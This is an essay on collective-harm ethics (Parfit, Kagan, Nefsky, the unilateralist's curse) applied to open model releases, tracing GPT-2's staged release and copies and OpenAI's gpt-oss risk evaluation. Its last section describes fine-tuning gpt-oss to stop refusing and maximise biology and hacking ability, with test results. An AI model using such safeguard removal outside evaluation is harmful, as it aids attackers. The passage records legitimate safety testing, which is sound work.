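Parfit separates two senses of "wrong", so murderers whom this seems to acquit may still have acted wrongly in one of them. An act is objectively wrong if the agent ought not to do it given all the relevant facts, and subjectively wrong if he ought not to do it given what he has reason to believe. The two standards recommend different acts in another mine example, where miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts and the rescuers think each shaft equally likely. Closing one floodgate saves ten men if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse. Closing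 a third saves nine men wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third, because either of the others would save only five men on average. They know in advance that this isn't objectively the best act, because with full information they could save one more. Parfit thinks that decisions and blame should follow the subjective standard.

By that standard, the gunmen are usually to blame. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to believe he was ending a life, and he deserves the same blame as any other murderer. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other's shot more likely.

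The hard case is when each gunman expected the other to shoot and they had no agreement. Parfit pictures outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. The gunmen are standing in a flat valley that they can climb out of only if both move. A gunman loses nothing by holding fire, can't make the outcome worse, and will save the victim if the other does the same. So each ought to hold fire if there is the slightest chance that the other will.

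That reason no longer applies when there is no chance, and Parfit then has to appeal to the gunmen's motives. It is also weaker if holding back means giving up a real benefit, because someone who does so for the sake of joint restraint, when nobody else will hold back, makes the outcome slightly worse.

Jackson's approach explains why the victim's family can complain of what happened to him, but it is less help to a person deciding whether to fire. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, the American philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) considers group duties and finds it unclear how they bear on a member of the group. If every member inherits the group's duty, we still need to know what he should do when it conflicts with his own duty to bring about the best outcome he can. If members don't inherit it, the group may be guilty while everyone in it goes on acting as before.

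### One chance in *N* of doing *N* times the harm

Kagan thinks consequentialists can do without group duties because individual acts often do make a difference, or at least might. His main example is buying a chicken. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the buyer enjoys eating it. A butcher doesn't telephone the farm after every sale. He orders another crate, let us say of 25 birds, each time he has sold about 25. Most purchases therefore change nothing, but a purchase that sets off an order condemns 25 chickens:

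**expected harm = (1 ÷ 25) × 25 chickens = 1 chicken**

The size of the crate doesn't affect the expected harm. With *N* birds to a crate, a buyer has one chance in *N* of causing the suffering of *N* birds. *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, reduces the argument to the same calculation, in which 1/*N* × *N* equals one chicken death. The expected harm of one purchase equals the average harm of all purchases. If the purchases do more harm than good on average, each does so in expectation, and a consequentialist can condemn it without mentioning groups.

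Kagan points out that every customer makes a difference if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and otherwise none does. The twenty-fifth customer is therefore no guiltier than the other 24. Suppose that 67 people buy chickens on a certain day, so the butcher orders two crates. If any one of them had stayed away, including the fiftieth, he would have sold 66 and still ordered two, so nobody made a difference. If exactly 50 people had bought chickens, all 50 would have made a difference, because 49 sales lead to only one crate. A customer who knows nothing about the total should put the chance that it is a multiple of 25 at one in 25, which gives the same answer as before.

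The torturers seem a harder case, because no turn of the switch seems to have any chance of making a noticeable difference, but Kagan argues that such cases are impossible. If we ask the victim after every turn whether he is in pain, he says no at the start and yes after the thousandth turn. If every state felt the same as the one before it, he would have to give the same answer every time. So his answer must change somewhere, if only from a confident no to a hesitant one, or from reporting discomfort ten times in a hundred to reporting it eleven times. At least one turn therefore changes how he feels, which makes the case another version of the butcher's shop. Kagan concludes that one person's act might make a difference.

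Kagan's argument depends on the shopper not knowing whether his purchase will make a difference. He imagines a shopper who is given proof that the butcher orders chickens in multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy one today. This shopper knows that his purchase will be the sixty-seventh and can't affect any chicken. Its expected harm is zero, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists then have no objection to it, apart from any influence it has on other shoppers.

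### Buffers and blurred thresholds

Real shoppers rarely get such a call, but they often know something about where the threshold lies. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) describes Richard, who makes paper T-shirts. He prints 20,000 at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest in a stove. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. So the 18,001st sale would cause 5,000 extra shirts, and by the butcher's arithmetic each sale should cause one extra shirt on average.

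It causes almost none. Sales have never come near 18,000, and Richard's customers have no reason to think that total is as likely as any other. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500 (an invented figure). The chance that one more sale crosses the 18,000 threshold is then about one in 80 billion, and the expected effect is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. The unsold stock absorbs whatever one customer does.

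Budolfson thinks meat works in much the same way. Shops send some of their out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, so these buffers absorb the effect of a single uneaten steak before anyone breeds fewer animals. The reliability of the buffers matters more than their size. An election is similar when everybody knows that one candidate has a solid lead. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that one person among *n* has one chance in *n* of being decisive, because the chance depends on how far the expected total is from the threshold, and people usually have some evidence about that.

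The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whose argument about chickens Budolfson attacks, replies that the critics haven't undermined his calculations, and that somewhat different figures wouldn't justify eating meat anyway. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), another post on the same blog, makes a subtler reply. The worry about consequentialism was that a group can end up with a bad result even though each member follows the theory correctly. But where a buffer is so large that one person's restraint is pointless, the restraint of a moderately large group may be pointless too, and then the theory gives the group and the individual the same advice. This seems right when the buffer is large enough to absorb the effect of a whole campaign. It is less convincing when a group could get past the buffer but its members can't tell whether enough of them will act.

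The philosopher Julia Nefsky questions whether there has to be a threshold. Her 2011 reply to Kagan discusses a village where each angler takes one fish too many, so that the stock can no longer replenish itself. Kagan assumes that the loss of some particular fish makes recovery impossible. Nefsky suggests that there may be no sharp boundary between a stock that can recover and one that can't, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. If so, there is no fatal fish that each angler has one chance in *N* of taking.

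She finds serious shortcomings in Kagan's proof but doesn't show that he is wrong about thresholds, according to Gunnemyr's *Making a vague difference* (2024). Even if the boundary is vague, each fish caught might slightly lower the stock's chances of recovery. Every angler would then do a small amount of harm, and Glover's way of counting beans would apply.

Neither dispute helps with the case of the gunmen. The harm a bullet does is not vague, and a gunman who knows that the other man will shoot is in the same position as the shopper who got the telephone call.

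### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is to distinguish "my act makes no difference" from "my act is useless". Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton and thinks of her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory. If someone points out that one vote won't change the result, she will probably say instead that she wanted to express her support or do her duty as a citizen. Nefsky thinks there was something right in the woman's original view.

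*How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) gives the full theory. Roughly, a contribution helps to bring about an outcome if it can be part of the cause and if, when someone makes it, the outcome might still fail to occur for lack of enough such contributions. Pouring a pint into a half-empty water cart helps, even if that pint leaves nobody feeling any better, because the men might still go thirsty for lack of water. A pint poured into a full cart is superfluous and does not help. Likewise, a torturer helps to cause agony if the victims might have escaped it because too few torturers pressed their buttons.

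This fits what many people think about voting, petitions and boycotts. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo raises two objections to Nefsky's account. The first is that it gives the wrong results in a range of cases, which casts doubt on whether helping is ever a reason to act. The second is that, even if people sometimes have a reason to contribute when they can't make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies.

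It is also hard to say how strong the reason to help is. Suppose someone can either pour her pint into the cart, where it will help but relieve nobody's thirst, or give it to a man at the roadside whose thirst it will relieve. She should obviously give it to the man. If the reason to help weakens as the chance of affecting anyone shrinks, it starts to look the same as a reason based on expected value. If it doesn't weaken, a person could have a strong reason to keep helping in ways that will almost certainly benefit nobody.

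### Five developers and one capability

Suppose that five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous capability. Once any of them publishes its weights, attackers have all they need, and 100 serious attacks follow. Releasing the other four models adds nothing to the damage. Each release also does a little good, worth much less than preventing the attacks. Assume that the timing of the first release doesn't matter and that all five developers have equally good safeguards. All five publish, one after another.

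| View | First to publish | Second | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Answers for 20 attacks | Answers for 20 | Answers for 20 |
| Parfit in 1984, if all five would have published regardless | Wrong, as one of five | Wrong, as one of five | Wrong, as one of five |
| Parfit in 1984, if the others published only because the first did | Wrong, alone | No objection | No objection |
| Jackson, and Parfit in 1988 | Wrong if the others might have held back | Not wrong individually | Not wrong individually |
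| Kagan's expected value | 100 × the chance that the other four would have held back | No expected harm | No expected harm |
| Nefsky's helping | Helps to cause the attacks if the others might have held back | Superfluous | Superfluous |

Dividing blame equally among contributors is the first of the mistakes Parfit identifies. The mistake is easy to see here, because a developer that publishes alongside four others could halve its share of the blame by persuading five more companies to publish.

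For the developer that goes first, almost everything depends on what the other four would have done. If each of them would have published with probability *p*, and they decide independently, then:

**expected attacks caused by the first release = 100 × (1 − *p*)⁴**

With *p* at 10%, the first release causes about 66 attacks in expectation. With *p* at 50% it causes about 6, and at 90% about one-hundredth of an attack. The simple rule of one chance in five would give 20, which is correct only if *p* is about a third. The four rivals are a buffer, like Richard's unsold shirts, and Budolfson's advice to look at the evidence applies to them.

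That evidence includes whether the rivals decide independently. They may all be watching the same regulators, or waiting to see whether restraint becomes normal. If each has a 50% chance of publishing but they will all make the same choice, the chance that they all hold back is 50% instead of 6%, and the first release causes 50 attacks in expectation. A developer that multiplies its rivals' probabilities as if their decisions were independent could underestimate its own effect eightfold.

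Parfit's principle about sets also depends on what the rivals would have done otherwise. If all five developers would have published regardless, only the restraint of all five would have prevented the attacks, so the smallest group includes every one of them, and the principle condemns the fifth as much as the first. But if the later developers published only because the capability was already public, the first could have prevented everything by holding back. It is then like the poisoner, and the rest are like the man who kills a victim who is already dying. If, among the later developers, only the third would have published regardless, the group consists of the first and the third. So "it's already out there" is a better excuse for a developer that would otherwise have kept its own model back.

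The principle gives little basis for objecting when one developer publishes and the other four merely stand ready to. Because the four haven't released anything, the developer's release isn't part of a set of harmful acts. And if one of them would certainly have published instead, the release doesn't make anyone worse off on Parfit's strict definition. The no-difference argument about AI usually relies on this kind of case, because it appeals to what others would do. Someone who still objects has to dispute the certainty, or appeal to complicity or to a constraint against supplying attackers.

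The second and fifth developers know that the attackers are already equipped, which puts them in the same position as Kagan's shopper after the telephone call. On the expected-value view, their releases do no harm and a little good, so they should go ahead. Nefsky's account gives no reason against it, since the attacks can no longer fail for lack of a published model. The second and fifth developers' cases are the same on all of these views. But the second developer can't use this excuse while the first release is still only a rumour, because there is some chance that nobody has published and that the second developer would be the first.

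It may seem too convenient that the fifth developer escapes criticism because four others were reckless. Budolfson imagines factory farmers who deliberately breed and waste more animals so that no single purchase can affect production. Act-utilitarians would then have to say that the farmers' extra cruelty had made buying meat harmless. The consequentialist can reply that the farmers are to blame, and that a shopper who refused to buy meat would not help the animals. This is a fair reply about the shopper, but it still allows farmers to make their customers innocent by breeding and wasting more animals.

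Parfit describes a conditional agreement in which each party promises to hold back if all the others promise the same. A group as large as the thousand torturers would hardly ever reach unanimity, but five developers might. If they trust one another to keep their promises, each developer makes a difference again, because the agreement fails without its promise. Parfit also holds that a person who did the best he could, given what everyone else was doing, may still have failed to do what he ought if he could have persuaded the group to do better. So even if the fifth developer does no harm by publishing, it may have failed in this way, because it could have contacted the other four before any of them published.

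## GPT-2, 2019: a model held back, then copied because anyone could copy it

In 2019 several AI laboratories faced roughly the same choice as the five developers above. On 14 February OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced a text-writing model called GPT-2. It published the smallest of four versions and withheld the other three. Other groups had the skill to build their own copies, and over the next nine months they had to decide whether to publish them.

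GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and repeating this lets it continue a story or news report for several paragraphs. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, or weights. The largest had 1.5 billion and wrote more coherently. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called this decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and give people time to discuss such systems.

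OpenAI's staff were also thinking about later models. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on interviews with several of the people involved. A senior member of OpenAI said that if researchers didn't start changing their publishing habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they wouldn't be ready in five years, when it would matter. The company also felt hurried, because in January Google researchers had described long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related design, and OpenAI expected Google to publish in the usual way. OpenAI took this as a reason to speak first, so that the public would hear about the technology along with a warning, whereas people normally cite a coming substitute as a reason to release.

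*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

| Date in 2019 | What became public | Parameters |
|---|---|---:|
| 14 February | OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 | 124 million |
| May | OpenAI's second GPT-2 | 355 million |
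| 20 August | OpenAI's third GPT-2 | 774 million |
| 22 August | A copy of the full model by two students at Brown University | 1.5 billion |
| September | CTRL, a similar model from the software company Salesforce | 1.6 billion |
| 5 November | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI had monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Some people there discussed using GPT-2 for spam or phishing, but they showed little technical understanding, and nobody seemed to be writing the code. The discussion had declined by mid-May, once the press coverage faded. Governments and sophisticated criminals are hard to monitor, so Solaiman and colleagues could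 say much less about them, but they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

OpenAI's outside partners had less reassuring results. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI said the small gap between the top two made it more inclined to release the full model. But OpenAI had itself released the 774-million version only that August. The full model's lead over that version was 0.19 points, compared with 0.84 over the 355-million version released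 in May. A developer that releases a model in stages can make each increase in capability look small by comparing each version only with the previous one.

### Two copies

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with this kind of model. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money copying GPT-2. Google gave him free computing time, which he valued at about $43,000. In June he announced that he would publish the copy on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

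Leahy published a long essay defending his plan and read every reply. He thought most of them agreed with him. OpenAI staff talked to him for an hour about disinformation campaigns, but he was still inclined to publish. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris didn't think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm. But he argued that someone would eventually build a dangerous system, and that developers would then need time to work on safety without rivals rushing past them. This changed Leahy's mind at once, because he didn't want to become famous as the first person to break a norm of caution.

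*The hacker learns to trust*, an online discussion of the episode, notes that the copy was weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had published. Leahy said that this failure had, if anything, tempted him to release it, and that holding back was mostly a signal of good faith. Like Norbert Wiener's refusal to send out his paper, Leahy's decision kept almost nothing from anyone. Any good it did came from making it easier for the next person to delay a release.

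On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its third version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a model that performed nearly as well as the full GPT-2. They and their colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a generator of fake news stories that researchers in Seattle had released in May to help people study the threat from such stories. They estimate that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided free.

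That figure covers one successful attempt. Shevlane reports that the students trained ten models using about $500,000 worth of computing, although the first turned out to be the best, and that Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. Google had a commercial reason to be generous, since models trained on its chips advertised the chips. The head of the Google programme asked the students to release their model quietly.

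### "Because you can too"

In their post "OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", the two students argue that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy. They had copied it as beginners, so a very large number of other people could too. They also argue that publishing a large language model was a reasonable first step against abuse, because such models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text.

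The students showed that copying was easy. They could have shown this almost as well by publishing their method, sample texts and costs, without the weights. The ease of copying was a reason to expect that someone would eventually publish a copy, but it didn't follow that the students should.

The fact that many people could publish the model also did not make it as good as published at the time. In February a professor had predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two, which was a fair forecast of how soon people would copy it. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by 20 August the company had spoken to more than five groups with their own replications, and nobody had yet published a full-sized one. Until the students released theirs, a spammer who wanted such a model had to train it himself instead of downloading it.

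The students' two reasons are also in tension. If copying was so easy that attackers gained nothing from the release, defenders gained nothing either, because they could also train their own models. The best case for the release is that defenders had less money than attackers, which is plausible for a university researcher facing a state propaganda agency. But a free model also helps attackers who are short of money.

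The students could have made a stronger no-difference argument by pointing to CTRL, which Salesforce published in September. CTRL was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer, since a user could ask for text in the style of a conspiracy forum. If Salesforce would have published it regardless, the students brought the capability forward by only a few weeks. However, to use this defence in August, they would have needed to know Salesforce's plans.

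Their release may also have encouraged others. The Grover team published its largest model in September, on the grounds that other large models were already public. The senior OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models contributed to the decision to release GPT-2 in November. By then, any one of the published models was enough for an attacker.

### The unilateralist's curse

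In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when many people can each do something on their own, it will happen more often than it should, even if they all want what is best for everyone.

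Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good. Each of *N* developers estimates the value of a release, and each estimate contains a random error. A developer whose error is large and optimistic enough will think the release beneficial and go ahead. If this happens to each developer independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one releases is:

**P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N***

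With *p* at 0.1 and five developers, the chance of release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Each of the ten is 90% likely to judge correctly, but the release will probably happen anyway, because the most optimistic developer can go ahead without the others.

One developer's restraint can still matter, as with the five developers above, because the chance that the other nine all hold back is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

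The curse also affects how a developer should interpret others' behaviour. Gokaslan and colleagues took the large number of capable people as a reason to publish. But if many people could have published and none had, that was some evidence that they had seen a reason not to, and that the students were unusually optimistic. The evidence was weak in this case. AI21, an Israeli company, followed OpenAI's release schedule even though it said people overestimated the risk of fake news. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that the company held back because it had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that publishing first would have been unfair. These groups also weren't deciding independently, so the formula applies only approximately.

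Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. The simplest of their three ways to follow it is to share information and talk. If that fails, each person can judge how good the act would be assuming their own estimate is the highest in the group. In an example in the 2013 working paper, where the typical error is one unit, each of two people should act only if they put the value above 0.54 units, and each of four only if they put it above 1. People who can't agree or do this calculation can defer to a law, a custom or an agreed decision-maker, even if they still think it is wrong.

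Leahy came close to following the slogan. He invited objections before acting, and he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 when he decided to hold back. The Brown students emailed technical questions to some of the model's creators and got no reply, but they didn't talk to OpenAI's policy team about their plan to publish.

The same reasoning can entrench too much caution. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. If a beneficial release needs the approval of ten reviewers, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly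 support their principle.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but notes that societies often depend on innovators who ignore majority opinion, and have ways of catching those innovators' mistakes. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to find them. He thinks the curse matters most for unlikely but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, and that future AI meets all three conditions. GPT-2 met only two. It was new and unregulated, and no later trial could stop a published model, but its likely harms were spam and propaganda, not catastrophe.

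It is also unclear whom a developer should conform to. Many language researchers wanted OpenAI to publish, so they might have voted for Leahy to go ahead. The EFF, an American digital rights organisation, accused OpenAI of acting unilaterally because it had broken with the field's habit of releasing models in full. The accusation has some merit, but a laboratory that withholds a model still leaves every other laboratory free to publish, which is a choice they lose once any one of them publishes.

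### Whom publication helps

People on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed ideas from software security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", and Gokaslan objected that security researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the comparison is misleading. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders because programmers can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to change. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

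In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession") or couldn't use it. It helps defenders more if they didn't already know about the threat, if many of them will work on it, and if there is a good defence that people can easily adopt. Nuclear engineering is at one extreme, since publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help defenders build better bunkers.

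Publication most helps attackers who can use the knowledge but couldn't have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Published weights particularly help people who can't afford to train a model. Solaiman and colleagues similarly expected GPT-2's staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills. A well-funded state agency could have built its own copy. It was therefore reasonable to say that some attackers would get the model anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable ones.

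Shevlane and Dafoe also address the no-difference argument. Attackers might discover the knowledge themselves, hear it from other attackers, or get it from another research team's publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to take account of discovery and sharing among attackers but to disregard what other teams might publish, and to ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" One reason to treat publication differently is that researchers can't do much about what attackers discover, but they can collectively decide what researchers publish. They never make that decision if every team justifies publishing by pointing to the others.

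An act-consequentialist can raise the objection Smart raised against rule-utilitarianism. If another team is going to publish tomorrow, a team that ignores this gives up the benefits of publishing today and protects almost nobody. This is a good objection when the forecast is reliable. But before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI didn't know whether or how quickly others would publish something similar, and afterwards it struggled to find out how far most replication efforts had got. When forecasts are this poor, less is lost by following a rule that ignores them, and the rule stops people from choosing whichever forecast suits them.

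Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They don't weigh the other benefits of openness, which could still justify publication in some of those cases.

### What nine months bought

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious actor had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the full GPT-2. During that time OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, though OpenAI thought a practical system might need at least 99.9% accuracy. Its partners carried out the studies of propaganda and credibility. The delay also started a debate about publication, which a writer at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the most attention-grabbing discussion of AI governance in 2019.

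The effect on other companies may have mattered more. In 2019 the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. In 2020 Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model and did not share its weights. Shevlane's senior source at OpenAI attributed both decisions to the concerns OpenAI had raised about GPT-2. The source had an interest in saying so, and the companies may have had other reasons. If the account is right, OpenAI's refusal reduced the supply of substitutes, the opposite of what one would expect from the no-difference argument.

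The delay also had drawbacks. OpenAI named only four outside groups as research partners, and most other researchers had to wait for each public release. Some complained that journalists had tried the model before they could. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought *not* releasing such models was the greatest danger, because defenders would have no way to respond when adversaries built their own. The EFF pointed out that Google had published an earlier language model, BERT, in full, and that much research had followed within months. Nobody seems to have measured how much work the delay prevented.

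Staged release also requires a developer to keep control of the later stages. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would lead to a flood of machine-written propaganda, but this did not happen, even after the full model became free to download. The delay therefore probably prevented little direct harm. Whether it was reasonable in February is a separate question, which depends on what OpenAI had reason to believe at the time, as in Parfit's case of the trapped miners.

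The absence of serious misuse is only weak evidence about how likely it was. Suppose one person had put the chance of serious misuse at 10% and another at 1%. The first expected no serious misuse with 90% probability and the second with 99%, so the outcome was roughly what both predicted. Someone who had found the two estimates equally credible should now favour the lower one by only about 52 to 48. The forum monitoring was more informative because it showed that the people discussing misuse lacked the skill to carry it out, and OpenAI had that evidence only because it waited.

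Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, reconsidered the decision five years afterwards. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that Clark thought people can correctly predict what will happen but have little chance of getting the timing right. He also warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. That counts against Shlegeris's argument to Leahy, which rested on dangers that GPT-2 didn't pose. But Clark was particularly worried about giving powers to governments, which rarely hand them back. A company can abandon a voluntary delay at any time, and AI developers could use the practice again when they had better evidence of danger, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

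In February 2019, OpenAI could not tell how many people wanted to misuse GPT-2, and it could not undo a release. That was a good reason for a short delay, even if serious misuse was unlikely. The reason grew weaker with each month that monitoring found nothing, and little of it remained after 22 August, when anyone could download the students' copy. OpenAI withheld the full model for about ten more weeks. It acknowledged that larger models were already public, but said it wanted to give other developers an example of a completed staged release.

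## OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025: measuring a release against what already exists

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, nobody had published a comparable model, and people argued about who might copy it. By 2025 anyone could download capable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, so OpenAI tried to measure how much its release would add to what these models could already do. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the results contributed to the decision to publish.

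*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk society faces because of open models, compared with older technology, closed models or another reference point. For example, a model that gives facts about a virus adds little risk if Wikipedia gives the same facts. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total, or absolute, risk. Catastrophes are too rare, and depend too much on circumstances, for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*.

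Marginal risk is narrower than the counterfactual difference because it usually compares a release with the world on the day of release and leaves out what rivals will do next.

### Six steps and seven kinds of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues adapt a method from computer security. Someone who wants to know whether open models make a certain kind of misuse worse should:

1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
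2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that exist without open models;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences;
5. ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse: phishing messages tailored to the victim, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, scams with cloned voices, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence at the fourth step, the comparison itself. Kapoor and colleagues say that none of the six is enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, though they don't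 call the studies wrong. Because of the same gap, none of the six shows that the risk is low either.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders can run the same tools on their own systems first. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent. People had long faked such images with photo editors, but an open image model can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and anyone can then use the result without skill. This had already hurt people, and many of the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone.

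In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reached a reassuring verdict on software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't tip the balance towards attackers. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later found that two closed models from April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. We therefore can't assume that the 2024 verdict holds for later models, and Kapoor and colleagues expected that analysts would have to repeat the assessment.

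They also say their framework can't settle whether to release a model. It has no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, and it covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

### The developer plays the attacker

Developers had usually tested the safety of an open-weight model by checking how often it refused dangerous requests. But an attacker can alter the model before using it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) simulated such an attack by training the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They then tested these altered versions, which OpenAI did not release.

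OpenAI considered an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker falls in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own closed model o3 and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking). OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too.

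| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks leave out | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about stages of a biological attack | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Lower | Clearly above all three |

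On the long-answer test, the altered model beat the estimated expert score of about 20%. The version OpenAI published scored zero because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would have suggested that the model had no ability that could be misused. The altered model did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, where a strong expert scored 54%. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web search.

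Extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. On professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, any gain was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed this mostly to general weaknesses, such as wasting time and giving up on promising approaches. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Needing that many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching published code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

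### A small addition, or none?

Later accounts of the biology result differ. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that OpenAI found the model not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Each account gives part of the finding by Wallace and colleagues, who write that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but does not significantly advance the frontier.

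So OpenAI said that its release made a small difference rather than none, and anyone who defends the release on these results has to argue that a small addition was acceptable.

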